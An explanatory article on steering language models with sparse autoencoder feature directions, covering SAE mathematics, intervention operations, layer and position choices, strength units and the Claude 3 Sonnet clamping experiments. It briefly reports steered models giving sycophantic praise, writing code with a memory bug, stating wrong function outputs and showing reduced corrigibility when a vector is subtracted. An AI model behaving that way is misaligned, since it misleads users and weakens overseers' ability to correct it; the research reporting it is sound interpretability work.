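# Steering language models with sparse feature directions, and measuring what the intervention does

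## What a sparse feature direction is

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. In the simplest version, an experimenter picks a vector that represents a concept, scales it, and adds it to the activations. One source of such vectors is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of these directions match concepts that people recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and nobody has to name the concepts beforehand.

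### From text to the next token

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The usual architecture is the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms that suit steering well. The model turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers works on these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts read the vector at a position through a linear map and add their results back to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

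The residual stream carries each layer's output to later layers and does no computing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, which makes steering possible. If an experimenter adds a vector after layer 12, all later layers process it exactly as if layer 12 had added it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the layers' linear maps to match, and get the same behaviour. Anyone looking for concepts in the residual stream therefore has to look for directions.

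After the top layer, one more linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, the prompt "They drove across the" might produce logits of 1.79 for "city", 1.10 for "river" and 0 for "bridge". Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The program then draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A small shift in one token's probability can therefore change all the text that follows.

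### More concepts than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation on input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ measures how far property $j$ is present, and $w_j$ is that property's direction. The best-known evidence is older than transformers: in word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". As a complete account the hypothesis is probably too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of interpretable concepts with a more complicated geometry than one direction. Steering with a single vector takes the simple version as good enough.

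A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is useful when concepts are sparse, because they are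 rarely present together and so rarely interfere with each other.

The drawback is interference, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Three unit directions lie in a plane, 120° apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first concept is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three concepts are present equally, their vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from a state with none of them present.

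Steering in the same plane can activate unintended concepts. Subtracting the first direction with strength $\alpha$ from the empty state, to suppress its concept, changes the readings to $-\alpha$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha/2$, so the ReLU passes the other two concepts. Real models have far more dimensions, so the overlaps between directions could in principle be small. For $d$ unit directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$, which is only 0.03 for 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions. However, trained dictionaries contain pairs whose overlap is far above this minimum.

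### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition suggests a way to recover the directions. If each activation is a sum of a few vectors from a long list, one can search for a list that makes this true across many activations. An SAE does so with two maps. For an activation $h$ at one token position,

$$z = \varphi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

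The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, nearly all of them zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the feature activation for one unit of the SAE's dictionary, called a feature. The decoder multiplies each $z_i$ by that feature's decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results to get $\hat h$. The difference, $h - \hat h$, is the reconstruction error. The papers on superposition also use "feature" for the model's own concepts, and it is an open question whether those concepts match the SAE's features.

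Training typically minimises the loss $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda S(z)$, where $S$ is a penalty on using many features and $\lambda$ is its weight (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*). An SAE allowed to use more features per token reconstructs $h$ better but is harder to interpret. If the penalty depends on the size of the activations, the SAE could lower it without becoming sparser by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate. Most designs prevent this by fixing the decoder directions at length 1, so steering with a strength of 10 adds a vector of length 10 for any feature.

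The main variants differ in the function $\varphi$ and in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU version zeroes negative values and penalises the sum of the activations, which also biases the surviving activations downwards. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models at scale. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged.

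Each feature has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active, and $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Steering uses only $d_i$. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the two vectors to be the same. In the Gao design, they start out the same but may diverge during training.

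Dictionaries have become much larger. Cunningham and colleagues worked on the residual streams of two small models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions, and much of their analysis used dictionaries with only twice as many features as dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features in a large dictionary can be dead, meaning that they never activate, so size alone is not very informative. Only about 12 million of the features in Anthropic's dictionary were alive. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures and reduced this to 7%. Even so, when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the reconstruction error evidently still contains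 much of what the model uses.

### Do the features mean anything?

An SAE produces numbered directions, which are labeled afterwards. In the automated method that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The language model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. On average, the SAE's features scored well above single coordinates, random directions and principal components, though the advantage shrank towards the last layers. Individual labels can still be poor. Among the first five features in one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

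In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the closest early study of single features, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer (not its residual stream) into 4,096 features. One of these responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. They then held the feature at its highest observed value, now usually called clamping, while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10. The continuations changed to match the feature's label, Arabic script. The SAE's training used no information about the model's output, so this change is better evidence than the label score that the direction has an effect in the model.

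Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that training has found the model's own concepts.

### Steering before SAEs

Researchers steered language models before SAE features were available. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to learn a separate vector for each target sentence while keeping GPT-2 fixed. When they added the vector in the middle layers, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, but it mostly failed when they added the vector at the embedding or just before the logits. They also flipped sentiment using the difference between the average vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative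 restaurant-review sentences. For "the taste is excellent!", smaller multiples of this difference changed nothing, a multiple of 1.5 produced a loop about bitter taste, and 2.0 produced "the taste is unpleasant."

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, activation addition, that needs no optimisation. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model processes a new prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

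A single pair of prompts carries a lot of accidental differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged them out over many pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D} \big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the answers that do and do not show a behaviour, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. The result is a dense steering vector, computed from raw activations without an SAE. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

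That unevenness has persisted. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested dense vectors on six models and 38 datasets. The vectors worked best where the gap between the two sets of activations was large relative to the scatter within each set (a correlation of 0.76). In synthetic data with a known true direction, the same ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector matched that direction. These are correlations, from multiple-choice tests only, but they fit the simple explanation that a dense vector works well when its examples isolate the concept and badly when the examples also differ in other concepts.

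Finding a dense vector requires choosing a concept in advance and collecting a labelled dataset for it. An SAE is trained once on unlabelled text and produces a whole dictionary of feature directions. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes this as scalable discovery of steering vectors, although simpler methods steered better in its tests.

Dense steering vectors lie in the same space as SAE feature directions, but using an SAE to break one down into features can be misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested this with a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B. The top feature had an activation of 95, but a vector of zeros gave the same feature an activation of 89, so nearly all of the activation came from the encoder's bias. The encoder was trained on whole activations, which include a large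 component that is always present, and the subtraction that produces the steering vector cancels that component. Feature activations also cannot be negative, so the SAE cannot directly represent a push against a feature, yet about half of the relevant features were more active on the examples that the vector points away from. Two features in this SAE had a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a push against one showed up as a spurious push towards the other.

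### Three ways to compare two distributions

We need a number for how much steering changes the next-token distribution. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, for example, adding a feature direction might lower the logit of "city" by 0.69 and raise the logit of "bridge" by 1.39.

| Token | Unsteered logit | Unsteered probability $p$ | Steered logit | Steered probability $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
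| city | 1.79 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| river | 1.10 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| bridge | 0 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.4 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over tokens drawn from one of the distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.6} + 0 + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.347 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL when it is computed with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters, since $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.277 for the same pair. KL has no upper limit, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to a token that has zero probability under $p$. Cunningham and colleagues used KL to score edits in which they replaced some feature activations with those from a sentence containing a different name. They measured how far the edited model's predictions remained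 from the model's predictions on that other sentence.

Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i| = \tfrac12(0.3+0+0.3) = 0.3$$

The total variation distance between the unsteered and steered token distributions is the lowest possible probability that a token drawn from one differs from a token drawn from the other, when the two draws may be correlated in any way. Suppose steering lowers the probability of "city" from 60% to 30%, raises "bridge" from 10% to 40%, and leaves "river" at 30%. The two draws can both be "city" 30% of the time, both "river" 30% and both "bridge" 10%. In the remaining 30%, the unsteered draw has to be "city" and the steered draw "bridge". No other pairing makes the draws differ less often, so the distance is 0.3.

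The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average $m$, here (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), and takes the mean of the two KL divergences:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) \approx \tfrac12(0.081+0.066) \approx 0.074 \text{ nats}$$

The JS divergence is symmetric, always finite, and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If a fair coin decides whether the steered or the unsteered model supplies the next token, the JS divergence is the average information that the token gives about the coin flip. Here it is about a tenth of the maximum. Someone who sees only that token can guess which model it came from correctly at best 65% of the time, which is ½(1 + TV).

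## How a feature is added, scaled or clamped during a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model, from the tokens of the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. To steer the model, a program runs it normally up to a chosen layer. It then reads the residual stream vector $h$ at one or more token positions, replaces it with a changed vector $h'$, and runs the remaining layers on $h'$. Once the program stops intervening, the model runs as it did before.

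When the change comes from one SAE feature, $h' - h$ is a multiple of that feature's decoder direction $d$. Adding, scaling and clamping differ only in how they set the multiple.

### Four operations

| Operation | New vector $h'$ | Multiple of $d$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with strength $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha d$ | $\alpha$ |
| Scaling by a factor $s$ | $h + (s-1)z\,d$ | $(s-1)z$ |
| Clamping to a value $c$ | $h + (c-z)\,d$ | $c-z$ |
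| Removal | $h - z\,d$ | $-z$ |

Here $z$ is the feature's natural activation at that position, so the feature already contributes $zd$ to the SAE's reconstruction of $h$. Scaling changes this contribution to $szd$, and clamping changes it to $cd$. Removal is the same as clamping to 0 or scaling by 0. Addition does not depend on $z$, so it needs only the vector $d$, whereas the other three operations need the SAE's encoder to run at every steered position.

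The differences show up when the same settings meet different natural activations. With $\alpha = 3$, $s = 3$ and $c = 5$, the multiples of $d$ are:

| Natural activation $z$ | Addition | Scaling | Clamping | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | 16 | −3 | −8 |

Scaling does nothing where the feature is inactive ($z = 0$), and most features are inactive on almost all tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports that in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had up to 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active per token on average. Scaling can therefore strengthen a concept that is already in the text but can't introduce a new one. Clamping raises the activation most where the feature is inactive, and lowers it where the natural activation is above $c$. Addition applies the same change in every context,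 relevant or not.

Addition and clamping also differ as the model generates text. If steering along a bridge feature produces sentences about bridges, the feature becomes active on those sentences even without the edit. Addition then puts $\alpha$ on top of this natural activation, while clamping keeps the total at $c$. With steering at a single layer, the edit can affect $z$ only by changing the generated text. The unsteered model would compute exactly the same $z$ on the same text, because everything that determines $z$ runs before the edit.

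### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two dimensions, $h = (2, 1)$, and two features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. Suppose that the encoder gives both features an activation of 1. The projection of $h$ on each direction, meaning its inner product with that direction, happens to be 2. Applying each operation to the first feature, with the same settings as before, gives:

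| Operation on $d_1$ | $h'$ | Projection on $d_1$ | Projection on $d_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Addition, $\alpha = 3$ | (5, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
| Scaling, $s = 3$ | (4, 1) | 4 | 3.2 |
| Clamping, $c = 5$ | (6, 1) | 6 | 4.4 |
| Removal | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |

Because the two directions overlap, every intervention also moved the second feature's projection, by 0.6 for each unit added along $d_1$. Most pairs of directions in a real dictionary overlap far less, but this interference grows in proportion to the steering strength. With an overlap of 0.05, adding a vector of length 100 along one direction moves the projection on the other by 5.

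Removal left a projection of 1 on $d_1$. The second feature contributes 0.6 of this because its direction partly points the same way, and the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct contributes the other 0.4. Removing a feature is thus a weaker edit than erasing its direction. Erasing the direction means subtracting the whole projection, $(h \cdot d_1)d_1$, which leaves (0, 1) and reduces the projection on $d_2$ to 0.8.

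### Editing the SAE's code

Many papers describe steering as an edit to the SAE's code, the list of feature activations, and never write down $h + \alpha d$. The two descriptions are equivalent as long as the program keeps the reconstruction error. In the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, the program first splits the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, $h = \hat h + e$. It then sets one feature's activation to a new value $z_i'$, decodes the edited code, and adds back the original error:

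$$h' = \underbrace{\hat h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i}_{\text{edited reconstruction}} + e = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

The decoder's bias and all the other features cancel. In the worked example, the reconstruction is $d_1 + d_2 = (1.6, 0.8)$ and the error is (0.4, 0.2). Clamping the first feature to 5 gives an edited reconstruction of (5.6, 0.8), and adding the error gives (6, 1), as before.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same procedure, computing the error before clamping. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, decode only the difference between the two codes and add it to $h$, which leaves the error unchanged. This step must omit the decoder's bias, which would otherwise add a constant vector to $h'$. Their edit adds a fixed offset to $z_i$, so the method is plain addition with $\alpha$ equal to the offset.

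If the program drops the error and passes on only the edited reconstruction, the model changes even when the steering strength is zero. The example's unsteered activation would become (1.6, 0.8) instead of (2, 1). In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the activations' variance, so dropping the error at every position could remove up to 35% of it. An error of that size is on average about 59% as long as the activation's typical distance from its mean, since $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$. GPT-4's predictions became much worse when it ran on reconstructions, which suggests that the discarded part matters for prediction.

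Dropping the error also spoils comparisons between the steered and the normal model, because some of the difference then comes from the SAE's poor reconstruction rather than the feature. The fair baseline in that case is the model running on the unedited reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) leaves the error out of its analysis of how features interact, on the grounds that a good reconstruction captures the dominant structure. This is reasonable for studying the features, but a steered model has to generate text from the whole activation.

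The clamp value $c$ sets the decoder's contribution, and it can be a value the encoder could never output. A ReLU encoder never outputs a negative number, but one can still clamp a feature to −5, which adds a negative multiple of $d$. Running the encoder again on $h'$ would not generally return $c$, because the encoder projects onto its own vector instead of $d$.

### Which layer

An SAE's feature directions apply to the layer whose activations it was trained to reconstruct, so choosing a layer usually means choosing among SAEs. After an early edit, many later layers can build on the concept, but they could also overwrite it. An edit after the last layer passes only through the final map to logits, so it can do little more than raise the logits of a fixed set of tokens.

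Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. They preferred the residual stream to the inside of an MLP because it is smaller, so the SAE takes less compute to train and run. The middle of the model is also a common place to add dense vectors, and the sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues worked there.

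The best layer depends on the concept. Chou and colleagues tested all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B for switching the output from English to another language. At each layer, they measured feature activations on 1,000 pairs of translated sentences and picked the three features whose activations differed most between the languages. They then steered with one feature at a time, adding the average difference to its activation. Steering at early layers had little effect. For Spanish and French, layers 29 to 36 were best at changing the language while staying close to the prompt's meaning. The best layers for Chinese and Japanese were at similar depths, but the pattern was less regular. Performance jumped at layers 23 and 29, where a single attention head contributed strongly along the language features. The best features changed the language for 85% (French) to 98% (Chinese) of 500 test prompts.

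This is good evidence that one feature at one layer can control the output language, but weaker evidence about the effect of depth. The offset was measured separately at each layer, so the steering strength changed along with the layer, and each score is for the best of three features. The output language may also be determined later in the network than the topic.

### Which token positions

A chat model processes the whole prompt first and then generates one token at a time. At each layer, the model stores vectors called keys and values for every position, which attention at later positions uses. Editing the activations at the prompt's positions in layer 12 changes the keys and values in the layers above, so the edit continues to influence the answer after the program stops editing. Editing only the activations at generated tokens leaves the prompt's stored vectors unchanged and can't affect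 the first generated token, because the model predicts that token from the last position of the prompt.

Researchers commonly steer all prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, only the generated tokens, or every token in both the prompt and the output. Templeton and colleagues steered every position. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added feature directions only to the generated tokens, always with a strength of 5.

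The same steering strength can have a mild effect in one of these settings and ruin the output in another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why one steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. To set up their experiments, they looked for the maximum useful strength in each setting, defined as the smallest value at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent.

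| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

These limits are for dense steering vectors and answers of at most 32 tokens, so the values don't carry over to SAE features. The limit is 5 when steering applies to the whole prompt and at least 50 when it applies only to the last prompt token. The total amount added doesn't explain this difference, because Gemma tolerated a strength of 50 both at one prompt token and at each of up to 32 generated tokens. One plausible explanation is that steering the whole prompt damages the model's representation of the question at every prompt position, leaving no intact copy, but Gao, Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

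*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared steering at different token positions, using vectors trained for each setting. On Qwen2.5-32B, steering the entire prompt gave the highest score for expressing the concept (1.58 out of 2) but the lowest overall score (0.88), which also counts fluency and following the instruction. Steering every prompt and generated token gave a concept score of 1.27 and an overall score of 0.93. Steering only the first two and last two prompt tokens gave a concept score of 1.33 and the best overall score, 1.16.

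So editing four positions can be enough to put a concept into the whole answer. But each vector was trained for its own positions, and Bao and colleagues warn that vectors made for the full sequence, including dense ones, don't automatically transfer to a few prompt tokens. These results don't establish whether an SAE direction would work there. A further refinement is to choose the positions during generation, with a limit on how many to steer.

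### What a strength of 5 means

Strengths are also hard to compare because papers use different units. Templeton and colleagues give clamp values as multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps hazard-related features to one or two times their mean activation on correctly detected cases. Jedryszek and Crook use the length of the added vector. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 20 and a mean of 4 on correctly detected cases, and is inactive at the position being steered. A strength of 5 then adds a vector of length 100 under the first convention, 20 under the second and 5 under the third.

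The vector's length matters only relative to the length of $h$. Most transformers rescale the residual stream at the input to each layer, so adding a vector of length 10 has a much larger effect when the stream has length 20 than when it has length 200. The stream's typical length varies between models and layers. Some SAEs also work on rescaled activations. Anthropic's preprocessing made the average squared length equal to the number of dimensions, so a typical activation in a model with 4,096 dimensions would have a length of about 64. A steering vector from such an SAE must be scaled back before it is added to the raw stream.

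The features themselves also differ between SAEs, and feature 1,000 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 1,000 in another. Jedryszek and Crook trained standard TopK SAEs on the same activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, changing only the random seed. Under a strict matching rule, fewer than 2% of the features appeared in all the runs.

Features with similar labels can also produce different edits. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAE with 1 million features had one San Francisco feature, which corresponded to two features in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. These narrower features have their own directions and maximum activations, so "San Francisco at five times the maximum" is a different edit in each SAE. Someone repeating a steering experiment needs to know the SAE, the layer, the token positions and the unit of steering strength, and ideally the length of the added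 vector relative to $h$.

### The clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published the best-known demonstrations of feature steering in May 2024. They clamped single features at every token position in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model, and compared the resulting answers with the model's normal ones.

| Feature | Clamped to (× maximum) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
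| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | The answer mentioned a bridge where it normally would not |
| Errors in code | 3 | The model predicted an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | The model predicted the output that faulty code would give without its bug |
| Functions that add | 5 | The model said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
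| Unsafe code | 5 | The model wrote a program with a memory bug |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | The model called the user a genius for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |

The results for the code-error feature are the most informative, because steering worked in both directions. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name, division by zero and invalid inputs, in more than one programming language, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped it to −5 and put an extra Python prompt marker at the end of the input, the model rewrote the function without the bug. They describe the rewriting as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

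Nearly all the interesting results required feature values far outside the natural range. Most experiments used multiples between −10 and 10, and around ±100 the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues suspect large values are necessary because a concept normally activates several related features together, while the experiment changes only one.

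Clamping a feature to a value as high as ten times its maximum activation is almost the same as adding a constant. The natural activation lies between zero and the maximum, so the clamp always adds between nine and ten times the maximum. The difference between the two operations matters mostly at lower strengths.

The researchers also removed features to find out which ones mattered for a particular answer. In an example they call somewhat cherry-picked, the model was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it gave Sacramento a higher probability than Albany. They set each active feature to zero, one position at a time, and measured how much the relative likelihood of the two answers changed. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active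 across the prompt, so how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much removing it will change the output.

The experiments are fairly strong evidence that the feature labels are right. The researchers labelled each feature from texts in which it was active, then steered with it in contexts where it was inactive, and the changes still matched the labels. But these are selected examples rather than success rates, so they don't show how often a randomly chosen feature would work.

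The same limit applies to a small comparison with dense steering vectors. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which feature steering had already succeeded and built a dense vector for each from a few examples. The dense vectors were about as effective in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. Choosing only cases where feature steering worked biases the comparison towards features, and the researchers expected dense vectors to do as well or better with more examples. The later AXBENCH tests, in which simpler methods beat SAE features, support that expectation.

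### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic also let visitors to its website talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. According to its *Golden Gate Claude* announcement, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement doesn't give the clamp value, so the public version may not have used the paper's value of ten times the feature's maximum activation.

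Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and stressed that it involved no extra training or hidden instruction to play a bridge. The edit was precise in that it moved $h$ along a single direction, but its effect on the text was much less precise, since the bridge turned up in answers to most questions, including unrelated ones.

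## How the strength of steering changes the next token

For a small steering strength α, the logits change almost in proportion to α. Adding $\alpha d$ to the residual stream $h$ shifts them by about

$$\ell(h+\alpha d)-\ell(h)\approx\alpha\,Jd$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the logits with respect to $h$. The product $g = Jd$ has one entry per vocabulary token, which gives the rate at which that token's logit rises per unit of strength.

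The approximation gets worse as α grows, because the layers above the edit are not linear. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) bounds the error. If $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit moved along $d$, the error in the predicted logits has length at most $\tfrac12L\alpha^2$. The predicted shift has length $a\alpha$, where $a$ is the length of $g$. Doubling the strength doubles the predicted shift but quadruples the bound on the error, and at $\alpha = 2a/L$ the error could be as large as the predicted shift.

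Normalisation is one cause of the error. Suppose $h$ has length 100, $d$ is perpendicular to it, and the next layer rescales its input to length 1. After rescaling, the component along $d$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{100^2+\alpha^2}$, which is 0.10 at α = 10, 0.71 at α = 100 and 0.995 at α = 1,000. Raising α from 10 to 100 multiplies this component by 7, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.41.

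### A three-token example

Even if the logits moved in perfectly straight lines, the probabilities would not. With linear logits, the softmax gives

$$p_i(\alpha)=\frac{p_i(0)\,e^{\alpha g_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{\alpha g_j}}$$

In a simple example, the vocabulary is "viaduct", "bridge" and "city", with base logits of 0, 1 and 3. A steering vector for bridges adds 2, 1.5 and 0 to these logits per unit of strength.

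| α | Logits | viaduct | bridge | city | viaduct or bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2, 2.5, 3 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8, 7, 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 6 | 12, 10, 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The logit of "bridge" rises throughout, but its probability peaks at about 0.42 and then falls back almost to where it started. The derivative of the softmax explains this:

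$$\frac{dp_i}{d\alpha}=p_i\,(g_i-\bar g),\qquad \bar g=\sum_j p_j g_j$$

A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than the current average, $\bar g$. That average starts at 0.26 and climbs towards 2 as "viaduct" gains most of the probability. The probability of "bridge" peaks at α ≈ 2.05, where the average passes 1.5, the rate at which the logit for "bridge" rises. A straight-line extrapolation from the slope at α = 0 would have given "bridge" a probability of 0.97 at α = 6, instead of 0.12.

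### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this pattern holds generally in a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping groups of equal size, called concepts. In their illustration, the concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any. A token $z$ comes next with probability $a_z$ if the context belongs to the same concept as $z$, and with a smaller probability $b_z$ if it doesn't. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

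Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a model that assigns each context $c_j$ a freely chosen vector $h_j$, which a linear map $W$ turns into the logits $Wh_j$. The model has no attention or MLPs. They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. The steering vector $v$ is the mean of $h_j$ over a set $P$ of $q$ contexts with the target concept, minus the mean over a set $N$ of $q$ contexts without it. Steering with strength $\alpha$ gives the logits $W(h_j+\alpha v)$, which are exactly linear in $\alpha$.

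Since training is perfect, each logit's shift per unit of strength equals the token's log-odds, apart from a constant shared by all tokens:

$$M(z)=\frac1q\Big[\sum_{i\in P}\ln p(z\mid c_i)-\sum_{i\in N}\ln p(z\mid c_i)\Big]$$

This is $\ln(a_z/b_z)$, which is positive, for a token of the target concept, and zero or negative for any other token. Every target token's logit therefore rises faster than every other token's.

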